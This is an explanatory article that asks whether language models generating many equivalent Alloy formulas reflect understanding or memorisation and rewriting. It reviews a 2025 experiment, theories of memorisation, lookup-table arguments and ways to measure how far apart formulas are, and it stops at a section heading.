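# Understanding or memorisation: how to judge a language model that gives many equivalent answers to one formal task

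## What were the models asked to do, and what did they produce?

A formal specification describes a system or a mathematical property in a language whose rules of meaning are exact, so a computer can check the description for mistakes. Alloy is one such language. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson introduced it in a 2002 article, and software engineers and university teachers use it to describe how the parts of a system relate to one another. Its companion program, the Alloy Analyzer, checks formulas automatically.

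Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write Alloy formulas from a description in English. When a user asks for twenty formulas that state the same property, a model may return a dozen or more that look different and are all correct. The model could have learned the logic, or it could have seen some of the formulas, or close copies of them, during training and produced the rest by a few routine rewrites. A 2025 experiment with Alloy raised this question but did not settle it.

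### The logic and its notation

Alloy describes everything with relations. Practical Alloy's *A relational logic primer* defines a relation as a set of tuples (ordered lists) that all have the same length. A relation made of pairs amounts to a graph, a collection of objects with arrows between them. The declaration `sig S { r: set S }` introduces a set of objects, S, and a relation, r, whose arrows run from objects in S to objects in S. For example, S might consist of the objects A, B and C, and r might consist of arrows from A to B, from B to C, and from C to itself.

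The formula `x->y in r` is true when r contains an arrow from x to y. A quantifier turns a condition on one object into a claim about a whole set. In `all x: S | x->x in r`, the condition after the bar is that x has an arrow to itself, and the formula is true when every object in S meets it. Alloy has five such quantifiers. The last column gives the result of using each one with this condition in the three-object example, where only C has an arrow to itself.

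| Quantifier | The formula is true when | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `all` | every object meets the condition | false |
| `some` | at least one object meets it | true |
| `no` | no object meets it | false |
| `lone` | at most one object meets it | true |
| `one` | exactly one object meets it | true |

The quantifiers overlap in meaning. Practical Alloy points out that, for any condition P, `no x: S | P` means the same as `all x: S | not P`. A person can therefore use what logicians call a rewrite rule to swap one form for the other by looking only at its shape, without knowing what P means.

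Two operators build new relations out of old ones. The join, written as a dot, follows arrows. The expression `x.r` is the set of objects that x points to, so in the example `B.r` contains only C. Joining r with itself, as `r.r`, gives the pairs connected by two steps: A to C, B to C, and C to C. The transitive closure, `^r`, gives the pairs connected by one or more steps. In the example it adds one arrow to r, from A to C. Closure lets Alloy define an acyclic graph, in which no path along the arrows leads from an object back to itself: `no x: S | x in x.^r`. Ordinary first-order logic, which has only quantifiers and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", cannot express that one object can be reached from another in any number of steps.

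A simpler property will serve as the running example. A relation is irreflexive when no object has an arrow to itself. One way to write this uses two variables:

`all x, y: S | x->y in r implies x != y`

Another uses one:

`all x: S | x->x not in r`

These formulas are equivalent, meaning they are true in exactly the same situations. If some object has an arrow to itself, the one-variable formula is false. The two-variable formula is also false, because it covers the case where x and y are the same object, and would then require that object to differ from itself. If no object has an arrow to itself, every arrow connects two different objects, so both formulas are true.

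One of the two formulas quantifies over pairs of objects and the other over single objects. Other versions differ less from one another. `no x: S | x->x in r` follows from the one-variable formula by the rewrite rule above, and `all x: S | x not in x.r` replaces the arrow with a join. Another version, `no iden & r`, has no variables. Here `iden` is the relation that pairs each object with itself, and `&` takes the overlap of two relations.

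### How the Analyzer compares two formulas

Nobody has to work through such an argument for every pair of formulas, because the Analyzer can make the comparison. The following is a complete Alloy file:

```
sig S { r: set S }
pred TwoVariables { all x, y: S | x->y in r implies x != y }
pred OneVariable  { all x: S | x->x not in r }
check { TwoVariables iff OneVariable } for 3
```

An `iff` ("if and only if") statement is true when both sides are true or both are false. According to Alloy Tools' *Lexical Issues*, the official reference for the language, `check` makes the Analyzer search for a situation that satisfies the file's declarations and assumptions together with the negation of the claim. Here that would be a set S and a relation r for which one formula is true and the other false. If the Analyzer finds one, it displays it as a counterexample.

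It finds nothing for the two formulas above. But replacing `all` with `some` in the one-variable version gives `some x: S | x->x not in r`, which is true if at least one object lacks an arrow to itself. A set of two objects is enough to expose the mistake. If A points to itself and B points nowhere, the relation is not irreflexive, yet the new formula is true. An empty set also exposes it, because `all` is automatically true of an empty set and `some` is false.

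The words `for 3` set the scope, which is the largest number of objects the Analyzer will put in each set. Three is also the default. With at most three objects, there are 531 possible combinations of S and r if we ignore the objects' names. The Analyzer covers them all by solving constraints instead of listing the cases. With exactly four objects, there are 65,536 possible relations.

According to Alloy Tools, when a search within a scope finds no instance, one may still exist outside it. For example, the formula `no x: S | x in x.r + x.r.r + x.r.r.r` rules out cycles of one, two or three steps. In a graph of up to three objects, this rules out all cycles, because the shortest cycle never visits an object twice. At scope 3, the Analyzer therefore finds no difference between this formula and the correct definition of an acyclic graph. At scope 4, it finds a counterexample, a ring of four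 objects. A counterexample proves that two formulas differ, but for short formulas like these, finding none is strong evidence that they are equivalent, not proof.

### Twenty formulas for each property

In February 2025, Hong, Jiang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin ran this kind of test on two language models in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*. They chose OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which both work through a problem in text before answering. They tested the models on eleven textbook properties of graphs and relations, including acyclicity, transitivity and reflexivity (every object has an arrow to itself).

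The researchers set two main tasks. In one, the model received a property in English and had to write Alloy formulas for it. In the other, it received a correct Alloy formula and had to write alternatives equivalent to it. Each prompt asked for twenty unique formulas at once, so each model produced about 220 formulas per task. (A further task had the models fill in gaps in partly written formulas.) An answer could fail in two ways. It could contain a syntax error, so that the Analyzer could not read it, or it could be readable Alloy with the wrong meaning. Adding up the results for the eleven properties gives these totals:

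| Model | Starting point | Correct | Syntax error | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | English | 107 | 57 | 56 |
| R1 | English | 158 | 35 | 27 |
| o3-mini | Alloy formula | 134 | 53 | 33 |
| R1 | Alloy formula | 148 | 34 | 39 |

The last row totals 221 because the published counts for one property, Function, add up to 21 instead of 20. This difference is too small to affect any comparison.

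When the models started from English, o3-mini was right about half the time (49%) and R1 nearly three quarters of the time (72%). Starting from a formula helped o3-mini almost entirely by reducing its errors of meaning, which fell from 56 to 33, while its syntax errors hardly changed. R1 did slightly worse from a formula than from English. Among only the formulas that the Analyzer could read, R1 led by 85% to 66% when the models started from English, but the two were level, at 79% and 80%, when they started from a formula. Much of R1's advantage therefore seems to lie in translating the English description into logic. Given a correct formula, R1 was no better than o3-mini at preserving its meaning, though it still made fewer syntax errors.

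The totals don't show how widely scores varied between properties. The lowest score was 1 correct formula out of 20, for o3-mini on reflexivity, and the highest was 19. Reflexivity is a simple idea, closely related to the running example, but it is easy to get wrong in Alloy. The obvious short version, `iden in r`, is incorrect in many Alloy models because, as Practical Alloy explains, `iden` pairs every object in the whole Alloy model with itself, including objects that have nothing to do with r. o3-mini may have made this mistake, but that is a guess. Its score does show that a language model can do well on most of a family of simple properties and fail almost completely on one of them.

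Giving the models a formula had an equally uneven effect. It raised o3-mini's score on eight properties and lowered it on three, while for R1 it raised the score on five and lowered it on five. With only eleven properties, a split at least as lopsided as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time if the formula made no difference, so the comparison between the two tasks is weak evidence.

### The memorisation question, and what the design leaves out

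The properties are standard ones, and Hong and colleagues concede in their introduction that the models may have memorised solutions to them. They argue that the number and variety of the correct answers are still noteworthy. For an acyclic graph, for example, they print eleven different formulas. The argument is somewhat plausible, since a student who had memorised one definition would struggle to produce ten others. But it depends on an assumption about how many versions a model could have stored and how many more it could make from them with simple rules, and the experiment does not measure either number.

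Hong and colleagues did not search any training data for the formulas, so we don't know which answers already existed in published Alloy code. They also tested only eleven standard properties, so memory could explain the correct answers for any of them. If a model had written many correct formulas for a newly invented property, memory of that property could not have been the reason.

A less obvious problem is that each set of twenty formulas came as a single list in reply to one prompt. A model writes its answer from beginning to end and can draw on what it has already written. If it begins with `all x: S | x->x not in r`, it can then produce `no x: S | x->x in r` by swapping quantifiers, and `not (some x: S | x->x in r)` by swapping them again, and each of these is correct if the first one was. Fifteen correct formulas in such a list may therefore be one demonstration that the model knows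 what irreflexivity is, followed by fourteen edits. Errors can spread in the same way, and a mistaken idea at the top of a list could account for a score as low as 1 out of 20. Asking for each formula in a fresh conversation would have removed the problem but produced many repeated answers.

About a fifth of the answers (179 of some 880) had syntax errors and did not compile. This is weak evidence against the simplest memorisation explanation, because a model that was only reproducing working code would not make so many mistakes. But memorisation can also lead to errors. Alloy's grammar has changed, so even a faithful copy of old code can fail. According to Alloy Tools, for example, older versions accepted round brackets in places where the current one accepts only square brackets. A model that has only partly memorised a formula will also get details wrong.

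### Newer models and later studies

Both o3-mini and R1 came out in January 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The closest follow-up is the first author's thesis (Hong, 2025), which has the same title as the paper, *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*. It covers 21 subjects instead of eleven and uses ChatGPT and Claude. It keeps both synthesis tasks and adds one in which the model judges whether a formula matches an English description. Hong concludes that the models "generally perform well" and can list several unique solutions. However, the subjects are again "well-studied", so using more of them does not weaken the memorisation objection.

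Other researchers have since used newer models to write Alloy, but for different purposes. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 requirements in English and asked for test cases, which are concrete examples, written in Alloy, of situations that satisfy or violate a requirement. They took 43 requirements from four small teaching models and asked for six test cases for each, 258 in all. When the prompt included five worked examples, 247 of the test cases (96%) were valid. Without examples, only 118 (46%) were valid. Most of the invalid ones had syntax errors, as only 137 of the 258 could be parsed. Cunha and Macedo suggest that the training data may contain few Alloy test cases, because most publications and courses on Alloy do not use them. If they are right, GPT-5's errors came mainly from the unfamiliar format rather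 than from misinterpreting the requirements, and a few examples were enough to correct most of them.

One of GPT-5's rare mistakes involved the running example, "Components cannot be their own parts". GPT-5 gave an example of a permitted situation in which component A was part of B and B was part of A. This arrangement is irreflexive, since neither component is directly a part of itself, but it is not acyclic, and the reference solution ruled it out. GPT-5 followed the literal wording and missed the meaning that people would infer from experience with physical objects.

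In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) started from Hong and colleagues' result. They had GPT-4o, a model older than o3-mini, write Alloy specifications for two Python software libraries and then write tests based on those specifications. GPT-4o produced syntactically valid Alloy in every run, without examples in the prompt. One specification revealed a real bug in a library that silently accepted duplicate names, although its documentation promised unique ones. This is a useful result on material much less standard than a textbook property. However, Rashid and Malik needed only one workable formula for each requirement, so they did not test long lists of equivalent formulas.

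*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 peer-reviewed articles and found that language models are generally good at producing and repairing correct syntax but struggle to get the meaning right. The 2025 Alloy experiment does not fit this pattern well, because both models made at least as many syntax errors as errors of meaning when they worked from English. Alloy is a niche language, and the models had probably seen far less of it than of more common notations, whereas the properties appear in introductions to discrete mathematics.

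That combination of rare notation and very familiar content makes good scores hard to interpret. Researchers working with TLA+, a specification language for concurrent and distributed systems, have run into a similar difficulty. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* describes tests of leading models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. Most of the specifications compiled and many ran without error, but when the testers compared them with the behaviour of the actual software, they found that some allowed states the real system could never reach. The testers call this fault "textbook modeling".

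## What could explain many correct answers, and what does each explanation predict?

We would expect a model that relies on memory to produce textbook modeling, where it writes down the standard version of a system and misses what is different about the one it was asked to describe. When the task is itself a textbook property, however, the standard version is correct. A model that remembers the answer and one that understands the property can then write exactly the same formulas, and we can tell them apart only by their behaviour on other tasks.

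### Four explanations

If a model gives fifteen correct formulas for irreflexivity, the simplest explanation is that its training data contained the formulas, or near copies of them, and it is recalling them one after another. Recall requires a large store of answers but no logical reasoning.

If the model is rewriting, it needs only one stored answer. It recalls `all x: S | x->x not in r` and produces the other fourteen with rewrite rules. This takes some logic, because the rules have to be valid, but the model never has to connect the formula with objects and arrows.

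In recombination, the model has no stored answer to this task and builds a new formula from parts of the many formulas it has seen for similar tasks. For example, it may have seen `no x: S` in front of many conditions and `x in x.^r` in definitions of acyclic graphs. It can then write `no x: S | x in x.r` without having seen that formula before.

The remaining explanation is that the model understands the formula, meaning that it has learned which arrangements of arrows make the formula true and which make it false, and can apply this knowledge to any relation.

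Philosophers often treat the first three as one position. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the sceptical view that language models store the answers to many questions and extend them to new prompts with "shallow heuristics". The three are worth separating because they predict different failures. They can occur together in a single list of answers, and the balance can shift as a model learns. The same paper describes a model that first memorised its answers, then learned a general algorithm and removed the memorised ones.

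### Why rewriting is hard to rule out

Hong and colleagues were most impressed by answers whose logical structure differed, such as a formula with one variable where their own had two. But two standard rules are enough to get from one to the other:

1. `all s, t: S | s->t in r implies s != t`
2. `all s, t: S | s = t implies s->t not in r`
3. `all s: S | s->s not in r`

The step from line 1 to line 2 uses contraposition, the rule that "if P then Q" means the same as "if not Q then not P". The step from line 2 to line 3 removes a variable that has to equal another one. Both rules work for any conditions, so a program could apply them without any information about what irreflexivity is.

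The same holds for a formula that Hong and colleagues single out as unusual, one of R1's definitions of an acyclic graph:

`all n: Node | lone (n.^link & n) => no (n.^link & n)`

Here `n` is a single node, so its overlap with any set has at most one member and the `lone` condition is always true. An implication with a true condition is equivalent to its conclusion, so the formula reduces to the ordinary definition, `all n: Node | no (n.^link & n)`. To write the longer version, a model has to know a fact about single objects and a fact about "implies", but it doesn't need to know anything about cycles.

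Rewriting also fits o3-mini's very low score on reflexivity. Working from English, the model gave 18 formulas with the wrong meaning. When the prompt contained a correct formula, it gave none with the wrong meaning, although nine had syntax errors. We would expect this if the model rewrote a bad formula in the first case and a good one in the second. Other results fit less well. When R1 received the correct formula for reflexivity, its wrong formulas rose from one to eight. For Circular, a graph whose nodes all lie on one cycle, o3-mini's wrong formulas rose from 10 to 17. Valid rules cannot turn a correct formula into a wrong one, so the models must have misapplied the rules or done something else.

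### Kinds of memorisation

Researchers use "memorisation" in several senses, the strictest of which is verbatim memorisation. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) count a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), continues with exactly the next 32. Even with this definition, they could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that earlier work had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computing set-ups. The definition also suits Alloy poorly, because a complete formula may be much shorter than 32 tokens.

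Near-verbatim memorisation allows small differences from the training text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measure it by the overlap in short runs of words between a model's output and the training text, with a threshold of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also define functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces what a piece of training code does without reproducing its text. To count as functional memorisation, the output must behave like the original on at least 80% of test inputs and have low overlap with its wording, and a similar model that did not train on that code must fail.

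Meeus and colleagues borrow a scale for such similarities from research on copied code. Two pieces of code may differ only in spacing and comments, only in names, in some of their statements, or in everything except what they do. The formulas `all x: S | x->x not in r` and `all s: S | s->s not in r` differ only in a variable name, while `no iden & r` matches them only in meaning.

For Alloy formulas, the definition of functional memorisation depends almost entirely on the comparison with another model. All correct formulas for irreflexivity are equivalent, so a correct answer always matches the behaviour of any correct formula in the training data. A match in wording is not much more informative when the formula is short, because there are only a few natural ways to say that no object points to itself. As Meeus and colleagues point out, a model may be reproducing something it memorised or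 "independently arriving at a natural solution".

### Could a model have stored everything?

The philosopher Ned Block gave a general reason why answers alone cannot settle such a question in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines programmers who list every such conversation in which at least one side's replies make sense. A machine then searches the list for conversations that begin like the current one, picks one and types its next line. The machine would always respond sensibly, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

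The argument applies to any finite test, including a test of Alloy, because the answers to whatever we ask could in principle have been in a table. To argue that a model understands, we therefore have to show that the alternatives are implausible, since we cannot show that they are impossible.

The usual objection is that the table would not fit into the universe. Block puts the number of possible strings for an hour's conversation at about 10<sup>1500</sup> and accepts that such a table may be physically impossible, but argues that a logical possibility is enough to refute a definition. Physical limits do matter for a question about real models. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a table could cover. A store as big as the universe, with one bit in every cube of the smallest length that physicists use, the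 Planck length, would hold about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of cases, so the store covers only about log<sub>2</sub>(5 × 10<sup>183</sup>) ≈ 610 bits of conversation. Speech carries roughly 17 bits per second, so the machine would run out of answers after 37 seconds, or 27 if we allow time for signals to cross the store.

Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, calculates that a table of the sums of any twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, so it cannot exist. A table for two ten-digit numbers would need 10<sup>20</sup>, which Levesque considered just about possible to build. The reply that a table would be too large therefore depends on the size of the task. It fails for the Alloy experiment, because the 220 formulas in each task take up about 11 kilobytes at 50 characters each.

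The reply does apply if a tester can choose freely from a large enough range of properties. Relations on three objects come in 104 patterns, if two relations count as the same when renaming the objects turns one into the other. Each property is true of some patterns and false of the rest, so there are 2<sup>104</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>, properties. With four objects there are 3,044 patterns and about 10<sup>916</sup> properties, far too many to list in Shieber's universe. Most of these would need very long formulas, so a realistic test draws on a much smaller range. Even so, correct answers are much harder to explain by recall when the property is new and was chosen after the model's training ended than when it comes from a textbook.

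Size rules out only a table of complete answers. Block also suggests a machine that needs less storage, with a small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like that of ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum. ELIZA could turn "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" by swapping pronouns. Rewriting works similarly and needs very little storage, but its tricks preserve meaning.

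It is fair to ask anyone who explains Alloy answers by rewriting which stored formula the model started from and which rules it used, because it is too easy to say only that there must be some trick. McDermott (2013) makes a similar demand in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insisting that anyone who uses Block's argument must mean a complete table and not a vaguely imagined set of tricks.

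### Predictions

Following rules can itself be a kind of knowledge. Levesque describes a short book containing a table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying. Someone who memorises it can add, Levesque argues, even without having heard of addition, because the method extends easily to numbers of any length. By contrast, *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. By Levesque's standard, a model with a good set of rewrite rules knows how to transform formulas, though it may still be unable to determine whether a particular graph satisfies one.

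For this reason it makes little sense to ask whether a model understands a property, yes or no. Understanding involves several abilities, and a model can have each to a different degree, as R1's results showed for translating English and preserving a formula's meaning.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for five such abilities. A meaning-altering change is a small edit that makes the familiar answer wrong, such as asking for a relation in which exactly one object points to itself. A near miss is a formula that looks right but is not equivalent to the correct one. A required form might be a formula with no variables.

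| Test | Recall | Rewriting | Recombination | Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar property | Fails | Fails from English, but can vary a correct formula if given one | Succeeds if the property resembles familiar ones, and gets worse as the resemblance fades | Succeeds, with more errors as the property gets more complex |
| Meaning-altering change | Gives the familiar answer | Gives many versions of the familiar answer, unless the prompt contains the new formula | Handles common changes and misses rare ones | Changes the answer to fit |
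| Kinds of error | Outdated or garbled code, or the answer to a similar property | One wrong starting formula, repeated in different versions | Parts that are correct separately but do not fit together | Scattered slips, which a counterexample helps to correct |
| Judging near misses | Guesses, unless it has stored the comparison | Confirms equivalence where its rules connect two formulas, but cannot find a situation that separates them | Accepts near misses that look familiar | Rejects them and gives a situation that separates the two formulas |
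| Required form | Succeeds only if a stored answer has that form | Succeeds if its rules lead there, but cannot tell when no such formula exists | Gets the form right but may lose the meaning | Usually succeeds, and can sometimes explain why no such formula exists |

The table omits the number of correct answers because all four explanations allow for many. The predictions of rewriting and grasp differ most clearly when the model starts from English, with no formula to copy, and when it has to describe a situation where one formula holds and another doesn't.

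These predictions are tendencies, so a single result will rarely show which explanation is right. People who understand a property still make mistakes, especially in a notation they seldom use. Recombination is the hardest explanation to test, because almost any success could come from resemblance to something in the training data. It makes a testable prediction only if the tester says in advance which tasks count as similar.

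### Open problems and textbook exercises

Language models can do more than recall, so we can't assume that they recalled the Alloy answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reviewed the evidence available at the time and concluded, with some qualifications, that models do more than repeat common patterns from their training data. The evidence for this is now much stronger.

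On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. The model constructed sets of points, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simplified version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model had no existing answer to recall, and most experts had expected the conjecture to be true.

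The disproof is weaker evidence against recombination. One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, writes that many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But existing ideas can be combined in a vast number of ways, and almost none of them yield a valid proof. To find one that does, a model must be able to tell, at least some of the time, what follows from what, so recombination at this level is no longer clearly an alternative to understanding.

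None of this shows how a model answered a textbook exercise, because a model that can reason may not have done so in that case. A mathematician who could derive the definition of an irreflexive relation will normally just remember it, and a capable model may do the same. A model that recalls one answer may still be able to work out another.

A reader also can't always tell from the answer itself whether a system looked it up or worked it out. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the same problem to a system of many AI agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro after the disproof had appeared. The system produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. Someone who saw only the draft might suspect that the system had looked the proof up. The evidence against this is that the researchers had turned off internet access and that the draft came out of 15 rounds of partial results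 and failed attempts. For the Alloy formulas, Hong and colleagues report only the finished answers.

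## How different are the answers from one another?

Finished answers still contain some evidence, because we can work out how many steps separate them. If short, routine edits connect all the formulas in a list, a model could have written the list with very little logic. If some formulas are far from the rest, rewriting is a less likely explanation. The best list to examine is R1's for an acyclic graph, because Hong and colleagues print all eleven correct formulas that R1 wrote from the English description. The specification declares a set, `Node`, and a relation, `link`. The words after the dashes give a literal reading of each formula:

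```
 1  no ^link & iden                                       -- closure and identity share no pair
 2  all n: Node | n not in n.^link                        -- each node is outside the set it can reach
 3  not some n: Node | n in n.^link                       -- it is false that some node can reach itself
 4  all n: Node | no n.^link & n                          -- the reachable set and n do not overlap
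 5  ^link = ^link - iden                                  -- taking away identical pairs changes nothing
 6  no iden & ^link                                       -- identity and closure share no pair
 7  all n: Node | (n.^link & n) = none                    -- the overlap equals the empty set
 8  all n: Node | #(n.^link & n) = 0                      -- the overlap has zero members
 9  all n: Node | lone (n.^link & n) => no (n.^link & n)  -- an overlap of at most one member is empty
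10  all n: Node | no n & n.^link                          -- n and the reachable set do not overlap
11  ^link in (^link - iden)                               -- every pair remains without the identical ones
```

Here `#` counts the members of a set, `none` is the empty set, and `a - b` contains everything in `a` that is not in `b`. Hong and colleagues regard some of these formulas as simple rewrites of each other, but they think checking formula 11 takes "in-depth knowledge of Alloy".

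### Reducing the formulas to a canonical form

Converting formulas to a canonical form makes this kind of judgement more systematic. A program applies the same rewrite rules to every formula until each reaches a standard version. If two formulas end up identical, they differed only in ways that the rules cover.

The simplest rule renames variables in order of appearance, so that `all s: S | s->s not in r` and `all x: S | x->x not in r` become the same formula. This rule changes nothing here, since R1 called every variable `n`. The next rule deals with commutative operators, whose two sides can swap places without changing the result. The program puts the sides in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, and formulas 1 and 6 become identical. So do 4 and 10. (Hong and colleagues give 1 and 7 as their example of a commutative pair, but 7 has a variable and 1 does not, so they probably meant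 1 and 6.)

A third rule moves "not" inwards through quantifiers, turning `not some n: Node | n in n.^link` into `all n: Node | n not in n.^link`, which is formula 2. Another rule chooses one way of stating that a set is empty. In *Software Abstractions*, the standard textbook on Alloy, Jackson (2012) points out that `no e` means the same as `e = none`, and `#e = 0` is a third version. The program can also drop any condition that always holds, such as the `lone` condition in formula 9.

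Alloy treats a single object as a set with one member, so "n is in X" means the same as "n and X overlap". Formula 2 therefore becomes `all n: Node | no n & n.^link`, which is formula 10.

The other rule, that `a = a - b` is equivalent to `no a & b`, removes the set difference from formulas 5 and 11. It follows from two identities. *Systematic Generation of Non-Equivalent Expressions for Relational Algebra*, by Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, lists them as `a - (a - b)` equals `a & b`, and `a - (a & b)` equals `a - b`, for any `a` and `b`. If `a = a - b`, then `a & b` equals `a - (a - b)`, which is `a - a`, so the overlap is empty. Conversely, if the overlap is empty, then `a - b` equals `a - (a & b)`, which is `a`. With `^link` for `a` and `iden` for `b`, the rule turns formula 5 into formula 1. Formula 11 has `in` where formula 5 has `=`, but the two formulas are equivalent because `a -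 b` is always contained in `a`.

The table shows how the list shrinks as the program adds each rule.

| Rule added | What merges | Different forms left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 11 |
| Put the sides of `&` in a fixed order | 1 with 6, and 4 with 10 | 9 |
| Move "not" through quantifiers | 2 with 3 | 8 |
| State emptiness in one way | 4 and 10 with 7 and 8 | 6 |
| Drop conditions that always hold | 9 with 4, 7, 8 and 10 | 5 |
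| Write membership of a single object as an overlap | 2 and 3 with 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 4 |
| Replace set difference with an overlap | 1 and 6 with 5 and 11 | 2 |

Of the two remaining forms, `all n: Node | no n & n.^link` has a variable and `no ^link & iden` does not. None of the rules uses information about graphs or cycles. The rule for formula 11, for example, holds for any two sets, so a model could have written this formula by following a general pattern for set difference.

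### How one step can remove a quantifier

The two-variable formula for irreflexivity became the one-variable formula in two steps, contraposition and the removal of a variable. The second step is valid because the implication in `all s, t: S | s = t implies s->t not in r` is automatically true whenever `s` and `t` differ. That leaves only the case where `t` is `s`, so we can delete `t` and write `all s: S | s->s not in r`.

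Logicians call this the one-point rule, because only one value of the variable matters. In general, if `s` belongs to `S`, both `all t: S | t = s implies P(t)` and `some t: S | t = s and P(t)` reduce to `P(s)`. Software has applied the rule automatically for decades. *Provers/quantifier1* (Nipkow, 1997), a source file of the proof assistant Isabelle, describes a procedure that searches a quantified formula for an equation such as `x = t` and moves it to the front, where ordinary simplification removes the variable. A single mechanical step can therefore reduce the number of quantifiers in an answer.

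Counting quantifiers is also unreliable because some operators contain quantifiers that nobody writes down. A join contains a "there exists": `x->z in r.r` is true when there is some object `y` with an arrow from `x` to `y` and another from `y` to `z`. Jackson defines a transitive relation as one for which `r.r in r`, a formula with no visible quantifiers. Expanding it gives three:

```
r.r in r
all x, z: S | x->z in r.r implies x->z in r
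all x, z: S | (some y: S | x->y in r and y->z in r) implies x->z in r
all x, y, z: S | x->y in r and y->z in r implies x->z in r
```

The last line is the reference formula for transitivity in the 2025 experiment, except for its variable names. A canonical form that expands joins would treat it and `r.r in r` as the same answer.

Expansion also connects the two forms that remained from R1's list:

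```
no ^link & iden
no x, y: Node | x->y in ^link and x = y
no x: Node | x->x in ^link
no x: Node | x in x.^link
```

The first step is to write out what it means for a pair to belong to both relations, using the fact that `iden` contains only pairs of identical objects. The one-point rule then removes `y`, and the last step replaces the arrow with a join. The result is formula 3 with `no` in place of `not some`, so all eleven formulas now have the same canonical form. The operator `^` stays unchanged because first-order logic cannot express it.

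Alloy users move between these styles routinely. Jackson's textbook describes three: one with several variables, one that follows arrows from a single variable, and one with no variables at all. Jackson's example is an address book in which each name has at most one address. For a relation `r` on a set `S`, the same rule says that each object has at most one outgoing arrow, and the three styles give:

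```
all x, y, z: S | x->y in r and x->z in r implies y = z
all x: S | lone x.r
no ~r.r - iden
```

The operator `~` reverses the arrows of a relation. Jackson remarks that a variable can sometimes be "cancelled out", as when `all p: Person | p.uncle = p.parent.brother` becomes `uncle = parent.brother`. *Translating Alloy specifications to the point-free style* translates Alloy specifications into a notation without variables or quantifiers, to make proofs simpler. Jackson notes that some uses of quantifiers have no purely relational equivalent. For an acyclic graph, though, the textbook has both a version without a variable, which matches formula 1, and one with a variable, `no n: Name | n in n.^address`, which is not in R1's list. A model that had learned these two could have reached R1's other ten formulas by changing the names and applying the rules in the table.

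### Measuring the distance between two formulas

The number of different forms doesn't show how far apart they are. One way to measure this is tree edit distance, which treats each formula as a tree with operators at the branching points and names at the ends. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ASSESS*, apply it to mathematical statements written for the proof assistant Lean. They count the smallest number of nodes that someone would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other, and convert this number, *d*, into a similarity score:

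similarity = 1 − *d* / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

A trivial change to a formula can produce a larger distance than a serious mistake. The tree for `no ^link & iden` has five nodes. Swapping the sides of `&` takes one deletion and one insertion, so the similarity between formulas 1 and 6 is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The tree for `all x: S | x->x not in r` has eight nodes. Changing `all` to `some` gives the formula a different meaning but takes only one relabelling, so the similarity is 1 − 1/8, or about 0.88.

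The tree edit distance between two answers also depends on which edits are allowed. Barros, Neto and colleagues, in *Alloy repair hint generation based on historical data*, use this distance to give hints to students. In one example, they count four edits to change the wrong answer `all p: Photo-Ad | some posts.p` into the correct `all p: Photo | one posts.p`. One of these edits moves `Photo` up the tree after the minus sign is deleted. Liu and colleagues' definition would give only three edits, because deleting a node automatically attaches its children to the node above.

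Liu and colleagues try to correct for trivial differences by letting their program transform the statements before it compares them. If the transformations prove that two statements are equivalent, the distance is zero. This is useful for checking whether a translation is correct. But in a list of equivalent formulas, a perfect version of this measure would give zero for every pair, so it could not distinguish a varied list from a repetitive one. The existing version is far from perfect, with accuracies of 70% and 67% on two sets of statement pairs that experts had compared by hand (1,247 pairs in total).

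The measure of difference most relevant to whether a model is rewriting is the smallest number of rewrites needed to turn one formula into another. Formulas 1 and 6 are one rewrite apart. Formulas 2 and 9 are three apart. The membership rule turns formula 2 into formula 10, swapping the sides of `&` then gives formula 4, and adding a condition that always holds gives formula 9.

By this measure, the formulas in R1's list are close to one another. In the published numbering, every formula from the third onwards is one or two rewrites from an earlier one. For example, 5 and 6 each follow from 1 in one rewrite, and 7 to 10 each follow from 4. This is consistent with the suspicion that R1 edited its earlier answers, but Hong and colleagues left out the nine faulty formulas and may have renumbered the rest.

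### Searching for the shortest route

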